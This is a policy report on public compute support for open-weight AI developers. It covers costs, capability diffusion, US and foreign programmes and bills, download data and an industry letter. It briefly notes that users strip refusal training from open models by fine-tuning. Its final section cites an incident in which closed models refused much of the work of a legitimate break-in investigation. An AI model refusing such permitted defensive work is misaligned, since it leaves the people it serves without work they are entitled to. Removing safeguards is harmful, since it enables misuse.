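# Public compute for open-weight AI developers and the spread of dangerous capabilities

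## Open weights, compute and how capabilities spread

Public compute for open-weight AI developers means public help with computing power for people who build AI models and let anyone download them. The help may be free time on a government supercomputer, a subsidy for renting commercial machines, or a rule that gives these developers priority access to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists publicly funded AI clusters in the United States, Britain and the European Union; the American and British programmes are expressly intended to correct the imbalance between industry and everyone else. Supporters expect wider access and more competition. Critics answer that some future model could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that nobody can withdraw a model once its files are public. Both sides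 draw on the same few facts about how such models work, what they cost, and how soon one company's capabilities appear elsewhere.

### Weights and degrees of openness

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers over a very large set of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights file and a machine big enough to run it therefore has the model.

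Developers choose how much of a model to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a range of options, from models that only the company can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to full publication. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and change. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and code, under a licence that puts few limits on use.

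People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Meta's Llama models, for example, carry restrictive licences and come without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the account of training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Weights alone are enough for misuse, but the difference between open weights and full openness matters to a public funder. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of publicly run AI, point out that outsiders who have only the weights can watch what a model does but cannot check how its developer made it.

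Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Hosting sites can remove the model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. The developer can offer an update but cannot make people install it, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once or shut off the service. No one can centrally monitor what users do with their copies. Many models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models.

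An open model's release is not necessarily dangerous, because people can already do much of what the model can do by using a search engine or a closed chatbot. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the risk the release adds, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

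When Kapoor and colleagues applied this measure to earlier work on misuse, they found the research insufficient to determine the marginal risk. Most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weakness in the measure itself. If each release is judged safe because it adds little risk over the one before, many small increases can still add up to a large one.

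### What compute pays for

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Pre-training is the largest single computing job. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then prepares the resulting base model for use, by fine-tuning it and rewarding good answers, and usually needs much less compute. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little compute per request but continues for as long as the model is in use. Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute goes to inference, because popular services answer so many requests. Open-weight models need compute for inference too, and Tan and colleagues call the weights "inert" until someone supplies the machines.

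Most open developers work behind the frontier because pre-training is expensive. In its 2026 report *AI's Never Just One Thing*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, estimated that large open-weight models each cost roughly $1.5 million to $35 million in compute to train. The report cites estimates of $218 million and $334 million for two closed flagships, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Newer machines cost even more. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at three to five billion dollars.

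Even these sums leave out most of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with their spending on the final training runs of released models. The final runs took 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai; the last two are Chinese companies that publish most of their models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins, but they suggest that a company given a grant for all its final runs would still have had to fund 77 to 90 per cent of its research compute from other sources. These figures also exclude wages. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that research staff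 account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model.

Hugging Face's report is more optimistic about the same market, since much useful work starts from somebody else's weights. VibeThinker, a small model for coding and similar tasks, was built from a general base model that cost about $410,000 in compute. Adapting the base to mathematics cost another $25,000, and the last stage of specialisation $7,800. A developer who starts from existing weights can therefore do a lot with a modest grant, but someone with harmful aims could also do a lot with a modest private budget.

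Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability for less compute than the teacher needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, on patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not by enough to make up for a rival's ten-fold advantage. Smaller students lose more of the teacher's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. The owners of the best models can also prevent distillation by withholding them from the public. Even so, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of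 capability.

### Forms of compute support

Compute support is any public measure that gives a developer computing power for free, below the market price or ahead of others. Its forms differ in what the developer receives and who has to obey a rule.

| Form | What the developer receives | Who must comply with what |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of machine time | Free hours on a supercomputer | The recipient, with the terms of the award |
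| Voucher or cloud credit | Money good only for renting compute | The recipient, with the terms; cloud companies join by choice |
| Publicly owned cluster | Access to machines that a public body runs | The operator, with its own admission rules |
| Priority purchase rule | An earlier place in the queue, often at full price | The seller, who must serve the favoured buyer first |
| Reserved share | Use of a set fraction of capacity | The owner of the machines, if a law or contract fixes the fraction |

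Most open developers who get help with compute get it through grants and credits. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of fourteen open language-model projects, describes teams that combine compute from supercomputing centres, institutional quotas, cloud credits and partnerships with hardware firms. BLOOM, an early open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT models, was trained on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Grants can also divide a budget among too many projects. According to Tan and colleagues, European funders backed so many separate language models that no project had enough compute for a frontier model.

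Credits are quicker to provide than public machines because the cloud companies already have the equipment and staff, but credits send public money to the firms that dominate the market, as Sastry and colleagues note. A publicly owned cluster avoids that but needs a new institution and a way to choose among applicants. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends making that choice through tiers of access that favour public-interest uses, with published criteria and independent review.

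A compute mandate, unlike these measures, would force private companies to give up capacity. It is a binding rule that reserves a share of compute for a class of users or obliges sellers to offer it to them first. American law already has a tool of this kind in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government order standard products and require suppliers to fill those orders "first in line". The government is the buyer under that act, so open-weight developers would gain only if it passed the chips on to them or if a new law gave their own orders priority. Reserving a share of a commercial data centre would be a much larger claim on private property than reserving the same share of a public machine, because it would bind a private owner rather than a public operator.

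### The access effect and the performance effect

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability from the few developers who reach it first to many other actors. It happens even without grants or published weights, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of the process. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h depends on hardware. That budget yields a level of performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on algorithms, so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Because chips and algorithms both improve, the same money buys more performance each year.

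The access effect is that training a model to any fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford to do it. The performance effect is that any fixed budget buys better performance over time, including for the richest developers.

Suppose Capability X initially costs $1 billion to train, and efficiency improves tenfold each period. Three developers keep their budgets constant. The last three columns show the compute each can buy as a multiple of what X requires, so a developer has X once its figure reaches 1.

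| Period | Cost of X | $100m budget | $10m budget | $1m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000m | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | $100m | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | $10m | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | $1m | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The second column shows the access effect. As the cost of X falls from $1 billion to $1 million, one developer after another acquires it. The third column shows the performance effect. By the time the smallest developer has X, the largest can afford a hundred times the compute that X needs, and may have found capabilities nobody else has.

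If the smallest developer receives an extra $9 million in public support in period 2, it reaches X one period early. If it then publishes the weights, everyone gets X at once, including people who could never have trained a model themselves. But if the middle developer was going to publish in period 2 anyway, the grant doesn't spread X any further or sooner. How much a grant adds to the spread of capabilities therefore depends on what other developers release and when.

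The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Together, those rates imply that the cost would fall about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall. Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the price of using a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

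Pilz and colleagues also relax their assumptions, including the assumption that budgets stay constant. Leading companies raise their budgets faster than others can and keep some of their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. A performance ceiling narrows the lead, because once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits was twenty years ago, extra compute gains the leader little and others catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and later tools of its kind could help design biological weapons.

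When dangerous abilities appear first in the largest AI systems, the model implies a delay between discovery and general availability. Governments and companies can use this time to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or build defences with the stronger systems that leading developers still hold. Publishing the weights of a leading system ends the delay immediately. The value of the delay depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues think defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity than in biotechnology, where an attacker with a weaker system might still succeed.

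### Allocating compute as a policy lever

Governments can control AI chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical objects and the others are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make chips governable: large clusters are hard to hide, owners can prevent others from using their chips, operations are easy to count, and a few firms dominate key steps in the supply chain. These properties let a government see who is building what, enforce limits (some laws, for instance, attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute), and decide who gets compute, which Sastry and colleagues call allocation.

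A government can steer compute towards socially valuable work such as medicine or climate research, redistribute it between countries or from industry to universities, speed up or slow down the whole field, or pool compute in one joint project. Support for open-weight developers mostly redistributes compute. Differential technological development would make that support more selective by funding technologies that reduce risk so that they arrive before those that increase it. For example, a government might subsidise compute for AI cyberdefence, and might even require developers to open-source what they build with it, provided the result helps defenders more than attackers.

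Sastry and colleagues report several criticisms of allocating compute. Many economists would rather give people cash than goods in kind. Compute is wasted on a team without the engineers to use it. The strongest form of allocation, a state reserve that bought up most of the advanced chips and released them at a chosen pace, would put great power in very few hands.

A funder can refuse an open-weight developer machine time, attach terms to it or cut it off halfway through a project, but it has no similar control over the model once the weights are published. Any safety condition therefore has to take effect before release. Sastry and colleagues expect the great majority of academic and nonprofit recipients to use cheap compute well, but they still want oversight because poorly supervised public money has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other sciences.

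## Programmes and bills that give open-weight developers compute

The United States government helps fund one large project to build fully open AI models. It also runs a broader programme that gives researchers compute whether or not they publish the models they train. Several bills would extend this support, and California and some foreign governments have their own schemes. None of the laws, programmes or bills described here reserves a share of compute for open-weight developers.

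| American measure | Status | Money | Who gets compute, or would | Duty to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot | Running since 2024 | Up to $175 million planned for an operations centre; companies and agencies contribute resources | Research teams | None |
| OMAI, a project to build open models for science | Cluster running since May 2026 | $75 million public, $77 million from Nvidia | The Allen Institute for AI, with four universities | Fully open models are the stated product |
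| CREATE AI Act | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 | No sum in the committee's summary | Researchers | None |
| Great American AI Act, section on NAIRR | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Private donations and agency contributions; no sum set | Researchers, including those at small young companies | None |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Approved by a House subcommittee in September 2026 | None in the sponsor's summary | Nobody | None |
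| CalCompute, a planned Californian cluster | In state law since 2025 | Depends on the state budget | Not yet settled | None |

### A market for compute

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) made support for open models federal policy. It gives three reasons: start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can use them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government the task of creating a "supportive environment".

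The plan's main proposal on compute concerns how companies sell it. A start-up that wants a lot of computing power often has to sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud companies. Nathan Lambert helped write the Allen Institute's comments on the plan and later started the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. He wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that a start-up or laboratory must often commit for two or three years to get 1,000 chips at a low price. Chips available on demand tend to cost more per hour.

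The White House wants federal agencies to work with industry on spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities. In a spot market, a buyer pays the current price for immediate use. In a forward market, the buyer agrees a price now for compute to use later. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip costs $2 an hour under a three-year contract or $3 an hour on a spot market. The three-year contract would cost about $53 million, nearly all of it for time the developer does not need, while the spot market would cost about $4.3 million. A forward contract would protect the developer from a price rise while it raised the money.

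This would cost the government little, but the developer would still have to pay the $4.3 million. It would also help every buyer of compute, including developers of closed models, so it is a weak way to favour open weights. Lambert made a similar complaint about a change in that year's federal budget law that lets companies treat AI training costs as research expenses, which he thought mostly helped big companies.

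The Action Plan also recommends expanding NAIRR and encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It is a policy document and cannot appropriate money, so the agencies have to use the budgets Congress gives them.

### The National AI Research Resource

Researchers apply to NAIRR for computing time, data, software and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic science, started the pilot in 2024 with help from large technology companies. By 2025 the pilot had supplied more than 400 research teams, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. NSF planned to spend $35 million a year, for up to five years, on an operations centre.

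That comes to at most $175 million. The centre's job is to run the programme, with a new management structure and a single web portal for applicants. Participating companies and agencies provide much of the computing time, so the centre's budget is a poor guide to how much compute researchers receive.

Lambert supports NAIRR but doubts that it can produce strong open models, because it gives small amounts of compute to many people. Suppose the programme had 10 million chip-hours and divided them equally among 400 teams. Each team would get 25,000 hours, enough to run about 35 chips for a month. It could study or fine-tune an existing model with that, but could not pre-train a large one. If one team received all 10 million hours, it could run nearly 14,000 chips for a month. NAIRR in its present form probably helps people study open models more than it helps them build new ones.

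Public funding can also affect what researchers feel free to work on. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that programmes like NAIRR need safeguards to keep researchers independent of the government as well as of companies. Her concern would be more serious if the government also decided which models grant recipients could publish.

### OMAI, a public project to build open models

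The Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI, gives most of its help to a single developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that leads the project. In 2025 NSF committed $75 million to OMAI and the chip maker Nvidia another $77 million. Ai2 is to train models on scientific data and literature and release them in full, so that scientists can use them to process research, write code and make visualisations. The first planned uses include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

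NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national facility. Besides chips, the $152 million supports research teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico and at the University of Hawaii at Hilo. The project also includes training for scientists and other workers.

The project's computing cluster began operating in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says that the cluster uses Nvidia's B300 systems and that the company Cirrascale helps run it, but doesn't give the number of chips. As a rough upper limit, the entire $152 million budget would rent about 51 million chip-hours at $3 an hour, enough to run some 1,150 chips continuously for five years. The largest commercial clusters have around a hundred times as many chips.

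Ai2 argues that an open laboratory gets more value from each hour of compute. It estimates that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than the final model, close to the share Denain and Wu found at commercial companies. A closed company keeps the results of that work to itself, whereas Ai2 publishes its data, its methods and copies of its models saved partway through training, so other laboratories can avoid repeating the same experiments. The argument is plausible, but Ai2 has an interest in it and does not estimate how much compute other laboratories save.

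The project has produced several models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2, which works with images and video, beats the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new design, matches earlier models with much less training data, in some cases about half as much. Other developers can use published methods like this to train more cheaply, so OMAI can spread capabilities through its research as well as its weights.

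OMAI is the clearest American case of public money for open models, because the purpose of the grant is publication. Neither NSF nor Ai2 announced a safety test that a model must pass before release. Such a test would matter most for the work on proteins, where a modest amount of compute can be enough to train a capable model, as it was for AlphaFold.

Nvidia, the source of half the money, makes the chips in the cluster and gains customers when more people train and run their own models. In July 2026 it also published an industry letter in favour of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

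### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, appears to offer open-weight developers no compute, despite its name. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026, and a subcommittee approved it five days later. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans's office, describes a bill about adoption. The Department of Commerce would identify barriers that keep people from using American open models, work with American companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete. The bill's formal title, as listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), also refers only to "adoption and use".

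Commerce could still decide that the price of compute is one of those barriers and recommend a subsidy, which Congress would have to fund.

The bill's safety provisions cover foreign models. Commerce would assess the risks of models from countries the bill treats as adversaries, including weak safeguards against misuse and possible help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The summary mentions no similar assessment of the dangers of American models. A "qualified open model" must come from American developers and have no link to a covered foreign country, but the summary mentions no safety test for it.

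The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would do more for access to compute by putting NAIRR into law. NAIRR is still a pilot, which an agency can shrink or close more easily than a programme Congress has ordered it to run. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. The committee describes the bill's purpose as wider access to computing power and data for AI research, with no preference for researchers who publish weights.

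Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, set out a detailed design for NAIRR in a much larger proposal, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office published it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, meaning a bill that nobody has formally introduced. In July the two introduced its rules on audits and transparency reports for the largest AI developers as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill did not include the NAIRR section.

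Under the draft, NSF would set up NAIRR within a year and hold an open competition to choose an outside organisation to run it. The operator would offer a mix of public machines and commercial cloud services, without relying on a single cloud company. Researchers, teachers and students could apply if they were based in the United States and belonged to an American university, nonprofit, government agency or federally funded research centre. Researchers at a private company could also apply if the company was less than seven years old and had fewer than 500 employees, or if a federal agency had designated it as a start-up. The draft excludes anyone who works for or represents the government of certain countries, including China and Russia.

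A small company could therefore apply whether or not it publishes its weights. The draft provides for a shared collection of data, code and models, but it does not require recipients of compute to add their own models to it.

The draft would require the operator to set safety and security requirements for AI systems developed with NAIRR's resources, review applications against them, and audit the research. This is the closest thing to a safety condition in any of the American measures. The operator would decide what the requirements are, and could ask for serious testing before publication or only a short form. The draft doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for or what results would stop a release.

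Other parts of the draft would do little to fill this gap. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Few companies with under 500 employees and less than seven years of history earn that much, so the operator's own rules would matter more for most companies that NAIRR could help.

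The draft would require the operator to set aside a "significant percentage" of each year's computing resources for projects mainly about AI safety and security, or about other topics in the public interest. These projects would also get priority whenever demand exceeded supply. An open-weight developer might qualify by showing that its project served the public, but publishing weights alone would not be enough. The draft does not define the percentage, and the requirement would apply only to NAIRR's resources, so no private data centre would have to give up capacity.

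Funding is the weakest part of the design. The draft would let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from private donors, let federal agencies contribute, and let the operator charge users for anything beyond a free tier. It authorises no specific sum for NAIRR, but it would authorise $100 million a year for three years for the federal centre that evaluates AI systems. If NAIRR depended on donations, its compute would depend on how much chip makers and cloud companies chose to give.

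The GAIN AI Act, an export-control proposal, would have required private sellers of advanced chips to put American buyers ahead of buyers in certain foreign countries. It did not distinguish between open and closed developers.

None of these bills had become law by the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

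### California and other countries

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud for AI research and development, is not yet in operation. A 2025 state law on frontier AI, SB 53, created a group of academics, officials and others to plan it. The group must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and its work depends on state budget funding. The law sets general aims of safe and equitable AI and wider access to compute, but it does not reserve any of CalCompute for people who publish weights.

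The European Union tied compute to openness more directly in its Large AI Grand Challenge. In 2024, the European Commission chose four companies to share €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on public supercomputers. The winners had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a company could keep its weights private. The EU's AI Factories, which are centres built around its public supercomputers, offer free time to start-ups and other small companies, whether or not they publish weights. Their middle tier goes up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 70 chips for a month, and bigger projects must apply for a separate large-scale tier.

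India subsidises compute on a larger scale. In 2024 its government approved about 10,400 crore rupees, roughly $1.25 billion, over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, with a little under half for compute. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can rent chips from private suppliers, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost. The mission also supports a few developers of large models much more heavily. It allotted Sarvam, one of these developers, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If they ran continuously, the chips would supply about 18 million chip-hours, more than twice what the four European winners shared.

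Switzerland used public researchers instead of grants to companies. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, the country's fully open language model, on the public supercomputer Alps and released it in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. When the developer is a public body, it makes the decision about release, so the government does not need to write release conditions into a private company's grant.

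South Korea has made continued support depend on results. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models with government help, including compute, and planned to drop teams at regular reviews. It dropped two in January 2026, after reviewers compared the models' performance and examined whether each team had really built its own model. The case shows that a government can withdraw compute from a developer that fails an evaluation, although deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish is harder than ranking models by quality.

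## The case for public compute for open-weight developers

The case for public compute combines arguments from several sources, none of which makes the whole case. Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project argues that America needs far more compute for open models, whoever pays for it. The companies behind the July 2026 industry letter defend open weights in general and briefly ask for compute. Tan and colleagues argue that the public should pay, and the writer Simon Hedlin adds a security argument. The combined case rests on six premises, most of them empirical.

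| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Open models serve research, competition and users' independence in ways closed models cannot | Partly empirical, partly a judgement of what matters |
| American open models have fallen behind Chinese ones | Empirical, and measurable now |
| Strong open models need large, concentrated clusters of chips | Empirical |
| Private companies will not keep paying for such models | A forecast |
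| People would use American open models if these were good enough | A forecast, with some evidence |
| The world is better off building on American models | A value judgement, supported by empirical claims about safety |

### Ten thousand chips

Lambert launched the ATOM Project in August 2025 with the Interconnects memo *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He first argues that scientists outside the big companies test new ideas on open models because they cannot examine the inner workings of closed ones. In 2025, many of them were studying a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, mostly using Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert fears that if the best open models keep coming from China, American researchers and businesses will shift their attention there.

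He does not expect open models to catch up with closed ones. He told Turing Post that their value lies in a kind of exploration that companies cannot nurture. By that standard, a public programme could succeed even if the models it supported never matched the best closed ones.

The memo attributes much of China's lead to compute. At the time, at least five Chinese laboratories were releasing open models that matched or beat the best American one. Lambert proposed that at least one American laboratory train open models with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs, the chips most used for AI. By late 2025, The ATOM Project was calling for several such laboratories on its website. The project's supporters included the chief executives of Hugging Face and Ai2, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

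A laboratory needs so many chips because it has to run experiments while it trains its main model. Lambert therefore calls the $5 million cost cited for DeepSeek's V3 a misleading guide to the cost of developing such a model. The leading open models of 2025 had roughly 200 billion to 600 billion parameters. He also wants the chips concentrated in a few places, for the same reason that he doubts NAIRR can produce strong open models. Several large laboratories could still learn from one another. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) suggests that Chinese companies may already be saving money this way, because they use most of their compute for research and publish so much of it.

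Lambert put the price of access to 10,000 GPUs at $100 million or more, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. At $100 million, that is $10,000 per chip, which would pay for about five to seven months of continuous use at a rent of $2 to $3 an hour. Buying the machines would cost several times as much. Even so, the request is much bigger than OMAI, whose entire budget would rent roughly a ninth as many chips for five years.

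The estimate quickly became outdated. In April 2026, Lambert wrote in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in Interconnects, that the cost of training relevant models was moving from millions of dollars to billions. If a competitive model costs $2 billion, a $100 million grant covers 5 per cent of it. Lambert also thinks companies have a growing reason to keep their best models closed, because they can sell access to them. He expects more companies to publish small models and fewer to publish anything near the frontier.

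Rising costs increase the need for outside money, but Lambert doesn't assume the government will provide it. The 2025 memo calls on companies, philanthropists and public agencies. The 2026 article predicts a consortium of companies, each paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of a model they all need.

American companies publish open models without a subsidy. The ATOM Project's own list from November 2025 includes around 20 American laboratories releasing good open models and about as many Chinese ones, though many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. Amazon had released its own model, Ergo, by the time Lambert and Brand (2026) discussed the state of American open weights in *Podcast #21* in December 2026. The case for public money therefore depends on the narrower claim that companies will stop publishing large models close to the frontier, which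 nobody can yet check.

### Measuring who uses open models

The evidence that Chinese open models are ahead is much better. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, using download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. From November 2023 to July 2025, the counts are monthly figures that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, and Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious spikes. Since then, they have recorded the totals for all public models every day. They assign each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

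| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

China passed the United States in downloads of open-weight models in late July 2025, just before Lambert published his memo. Most of its lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models.

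Downloads are a crude measure. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. Chinese users can also get models from other sites. Lambert and Brand therefore checked two other measures. China's share of new derivatives, the adapted versions that people build from an existing model, rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of the text processed by the most popular open models rose from under 3 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. The three measures agree, although each has different flaws.

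The Chinese lead in quality is smaller. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024 and were still ahead in January 2026. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people who can choose any model tend to choose the best.

About three-quarters of all the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far cheaper to train than the large models Lambert wants to fund. A government that cared only about downloads could get them with well under 10,000 chips. Lambert answers that America needs a family of models, from small ones for phones and simple tasks to large ones for the hardest work.

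Lambert and Brand also devised a score for comparing models of different sizes and ages, the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = D(*m*, *t*) / C₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here D is the number of downloads model *m* has *t* days after release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class, *b*, had at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-placed model in its class had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8.

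Some large American models do very well on this score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was at about 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was at about 11 after two. Two well-known Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, stayed below 1, though the later GLM-5 reached 20 within a month. These scores support a prediction in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that American open models as good as China's would find users all over the world. But OpenAI and Nvidia paid for their models themselves, so the models' success is evidence of demand for American open models but little evidence about whether the public needs to fund them.

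Supporters also have a reason to hurry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. If that is right, the later an American programme starts, the more catching up it would have to do. The paper also notes that Chinese companies charge much less than their foreign competitors. A training grant would remove only part of that advantage, because it does not make a model cheap to run.

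### The industry letter

The letter that Nvidia published in July 2026 had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 250, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon, the chip makers AMD and Intel, the cloud company CoreWeave and Lambert's firm, Interconnects AI. Anthropic, which sells closed models, was not listed.

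The signatories make four main arguments:

- Access: start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- Competition: when many companies can adapt and offer the same model, they compete on price and quality, and so do the sellers of chips, cloud services and applications.
- Control: a customer who holds the weights can keep its data private, adapt the model, and go on using it whatever the original supplier does.
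- Defence: attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and study themselves.

They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix more faults in a model they can examine. Supporters of the defence argument often cite an incident from that month, in which Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused much of the work.

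The signatories' request for compute takes up part of one sentence. They ask policymakers to expand "access to compute for startups and researchers", invest in shared data and tools, and avoid early restrictions on open models. They name no sum, do not say who should pay, and do not ask for preference for developers who publish weights. A larger NAIRR would satisfy their request for compute. Their four arguments are about the benefits of open weights after release, and would apply equally to a model that Amazon or Nvidia had paid for. These arguments support a subsidy only if too few good open models would appear without one, which the signatories don't try to show.

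They acknowledge the main risk, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition would be the wrong response, but a government can decline to fund a model without banning it.

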